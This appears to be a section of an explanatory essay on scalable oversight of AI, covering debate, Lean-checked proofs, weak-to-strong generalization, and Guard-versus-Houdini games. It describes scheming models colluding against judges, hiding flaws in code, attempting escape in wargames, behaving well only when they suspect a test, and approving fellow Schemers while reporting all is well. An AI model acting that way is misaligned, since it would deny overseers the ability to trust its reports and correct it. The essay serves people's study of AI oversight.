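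Debate also requires the honest side to find the flaw, which in the original version could take more computing than any real machine can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces versions in which the honest AI needs only a manageable number of steps, even if its opponent uses vastly more.

A dishonest AI can still hide an error in a long argument. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes how Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into these "obfuscated arguments" in 2020. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one is false. The honest AI may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is false, and if it challenges a step at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the false one. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and co-authors proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem,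 provided that small errors about individual steps don't change the conclusion.

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not help people answer difficult questions about short stories, but a year later Julian Michael and colleagues found that it did. In the second study the debates were longer, and the judges could ask questions but could not read the story at all, which gave the debaters a bigger advantage in knowledge. That last difference is encouraging, because debate is meant for cases where the debaters know more than the judge.

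The check also depends on the two AIs actually opposing each other. Cotra's optimists think developers can reward Sycophants for exposing one another, while her pessimists expect most models to be Schemers, who would gain more by cooperating against the judge.

### VP ≠ VNP

Mathematics is the one field where a weak checker can already verify work at the limit of AI's ability. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later that day. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the result the most important of the year in its field.

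The theorem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For the grid

| | |
|---|---|
| *a* | *b* |
| *c* | *d* |

the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In a grid of 20 rows and 20 columns, each of them combines about 2.4 billion billion products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes only a few thousand operations. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and the new proofs show that the additions and multiplications it requires grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

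According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude's paper is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean, while OpenAI's proof has about 440,000. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a proof for human readers skips obvious steps, but a Lean proof must include every step, however trivial. A small program in Lean checks each step against fixed rules. This program can't discover anything and has no understanding of permanents, yet Aaronson considers its certificate considerably stronger than what a journal would normally ask for.

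People still have to check that the formal theorem is the one they meant. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) describes a mismatch between the two as the real risk, more than bugs in Lean. A mistake in a definition can make a theorem true for the wrong reason. For example, any statement about all even primes greater than 2 is true because there are none, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

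A stronger mind's work is harder to check when it takes longer to say what one wants. When Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over eleven days in August, people contributed only the one-line statement of the goal, according to Anthropic. The company Succinct, which used Claude to verify cryptography, reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that someone may have to read a thousand lines of Lean to check that a full protocol says what its designers intended. Nobody could write a formal statement of "run my company in my long-term interest", so for that kind of job, Wiener's problem of specifying the purpose we really desire remains unsolved.

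### Authors who may not understand their papers

Readers of a correct proof, and even its authors, may also not understand why the theorem is true. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 for this reason. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The organisers feared talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own papers.

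STOC's organizers also worried about a surge in submissions. The conference received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and they expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Its list of submissions shows 1,665, even though the new rules limit each author to five.

STOC authors may use AI, but they have to sign and publish their papers and record a 20 to 30 minute talk that shows their own understanding. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so the video tests the author more than the proof. A conference can reasonably reject a correct proof because its author can't explain it, but a hospital is unlikely to reject a drug that works for the same reason.

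### Weak models in the place of people

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so people will have to train and evaluate AI using their imperfect judgment. To study how well that might work, researchers have a weak model stand in for people and a stronger model stand in for AI more capable than they are.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. Then they trained a large model on those labels. If the large model only copied its teacher, it would end up no better. They measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

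share recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

where "best possible" is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the best possible is 90%, the share is one half.

When GPT-4 was trained on answers from a teacher model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about a quarter of the performance gap on language tasks. That share rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for favoring its own confident answers over the teacher's. Simple training recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

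A student can surpass its teacher because it already knows much of what the task requires, and the teacher's labels mainly have to show it which knowledge to use. This reliance on prior knowledge is also a weakness of the experiment. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who were good at these tasks, but a future AI may have no such text for tasks that no person can do. A future AI may also learn to predict human mistakes so well that it reproduces them. And GPT-4 had no reason to hide what it knew, so the experiment included no Schemers.

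*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 10 and the disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 6. A student that fits the labels perfectly never disagrees with its teacher, so it does no better. This is why the paper advises against training a strong model on weak labels for too long. It also traces the main limits to the teacher's quality and to what the training rewards.

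### Guards and Houdinis

Burns and colleagues' student was not trying to deceive anyone. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied models that were. In each of four games, a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard":

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third judges them.
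- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program that still has to pass its normal tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. Another model decides what happens.

Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play each other, and rated each model both as a Guard and as a Houdini, on the scale used for chess ratings. They then compared both ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

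In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more because the more capable ones were more likely to write a flawed program that passed its normal tests. They were no better at hiding the flaws.

The games are much simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and such models may not resemble one that deceives for reasons of its own. Many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person. Talking about an escape in a story is also very different from carrying one out.

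### One generation checks the next

People might be able to check the strongest AI indirectly, by checking one slightly stronger than themselves, which would help to check the next, and so on. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions an early version of this idea, iterated amplification, as a relative of debate. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI, developers train a new AI to match the team's performance, and the person then works with copies of the new one.

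The obvious objection is that errors accumulate. If each link in a chain holds with probability *p*, all *n* links hold with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Ten links that are each 95% reliable all hold only about 60% of the time.

But adding links to the chain also makes the gap at each one smaller. Engels and colleagues calculated how these effects balance. The next table applies their method to a total gap of 400 rating points, assuming that Guards and Houdinis gain equally from general ability. The important number is the Guard's head start, its lead over a Houdini of the same general ability.

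| Guard's head start | One link | Two links | Four links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

If checking is no easier than deceiving, extra links only make a chain of oversight less likely to succeed. With a large head start, a chain can succeed where a single Guard would almost always fail. For a gap of 2,000 points and a head start of 800, a single Guard succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, while a chain of eleven links succeeds 73% of the time. Whether chains of oversight work therefore depends, as in the factoring example, on how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one or to fool the checker.

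For their own games, Engels and colleagues estimated the success of the best possible chain across 400 points:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than it is, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

Even a reliable chain of oversight will probably fail eventually if people have to keep extending it. Engels and colleagues treat each new generation of AI as another chance to lose control permanently. If the risk is 1% per generation and a new generation arrives every six months, the probability of still being in control falls to a half after about 34 years. If the risk is 10%, that takes a little over three years.

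These calculations assume that the links fail independently. Models that learned from similar data may share a blind spot, in which case adding Guards doesn't help much. One failure can also make later ones more likely, because a Schemer that gets past its Guard becomes the next Guard and can approve other Schemers while reporting that all is well. On the other hand, developers can retest an earlier generation with better tools, which the formula leaves out.

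### When the applicant knows it is a trial

The child's third test, the trial period, works best if the applicants don't know they are on trial. Cotra expected capable models to work out that they were in training, because understanding their situation would help them perform well. This has largely come true. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation.

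This could make a good test result nearly worthless. Suppose a Schemer misbehaves in 5% of runs, but never when it suspects a test. If it never suspected anything, a hundred runs would have an over 99% chance of exposing it. If it is suspicious in 96% of runs and misbehaves in 5% of the rest, the chance falls to 18%, and testers would need about 2,500 runs to get back above 99%.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not behave differently as a result, and the 96% figure doesn't show that this one did. A high rate of suspicion also matters less if the model is just as suspicious when real users give it work, since a Schemer would then have to behave well there too. The danger is a model that can tell tests from real use. Developers can make that harder by building tests out of real tasks. Suspicion doesn't matter when the work itself can be checked. Lean, for example, rejects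 a false proof whether or not its author knew about the test.

Developers can also keep monitoring a model after the trial period, often by having another AI read its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, tracks the properties of models that make this monitoring possible. It reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected in May.
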